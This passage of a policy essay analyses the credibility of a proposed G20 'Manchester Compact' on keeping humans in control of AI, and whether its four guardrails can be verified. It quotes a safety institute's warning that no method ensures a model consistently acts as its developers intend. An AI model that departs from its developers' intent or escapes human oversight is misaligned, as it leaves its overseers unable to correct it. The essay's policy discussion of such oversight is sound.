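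Acts are hardest to fake when the rule-maker doesn't control their outcome. NIST could not control whether the world's cryptographers would break AES. Anthropic could not make software companies confirm the flaws that Mythos had found. Similarly, in a lawsuit, the government cannot choose what the judge will find in its file. Such acts are informative because a rule-maker with something to hide would avoid them.

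### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will chair the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027 and wants it to adopt a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
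2. Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Britain did well on releasing evidence. Burnham asked the AI Security Institute to publish its letter briefing him on the risks. Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, quotes the institute's warning that there are "no known methods for ensuring" that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. The letter is more credible because the institute could have reassured people and did not, though a body that wants a larger role also gains from alarming people.

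The letter raises a problem for the first guardrail, because if nobody can ensure that a model does what its developers want, no country can honestly certify that its models comply, and inspectors could not confirm it. The second and third guardrails are more practical, because an outsider can check whether a company reported an incident or let the evaluators in. The fourth is so broad that a government could use it to justify almost any restriction, and a sceptic would look for that kind of breadth.

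Britain has some advantages as the messenger. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Burnham presents Britain as an honest broker. The G20 includes the United States and China, so the same terms could apply to both. It also includes all four countries where the American accusation against Russia backfired, and a proposal from the whole group might be received better there than one from Washington. But Britain is an American ally and the home of Google DeepMind. Two days before the announcement, Burnham consulted DeepMind's chair and Anthropic's chief executive. Governments that see American AI policy as commercial strategy may see the British proposal the same way.

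The announcement doesn't mention expiry dates, inspections between states or a penalty for breaking the agreement. The institute plans to publish details of new standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami, which is at least a start on open design. It also offers to evaluate companies' models, but the government has only "asked" companies to be transparent.

Quek's results suggest that a promise this easy to make should add little to Britain's credibility. The government has budgeted £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defence and protecting public services, which is a more substantial sunk cost, although much of it would be worth spending without any Compact. A domestic law would be a stronger signal, because it would bind a leading AI company based in London before anyone else had agreed to anything. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI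 regulation* (2026) reports that the government intends to seek the international agreement first, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home. The government can fairly reply that most of the leading developers are in the United States, so a British law alone would do little to control them. But other governments can make the same argument about their own laws, and if they all wait, none will have sent that stronger signal.
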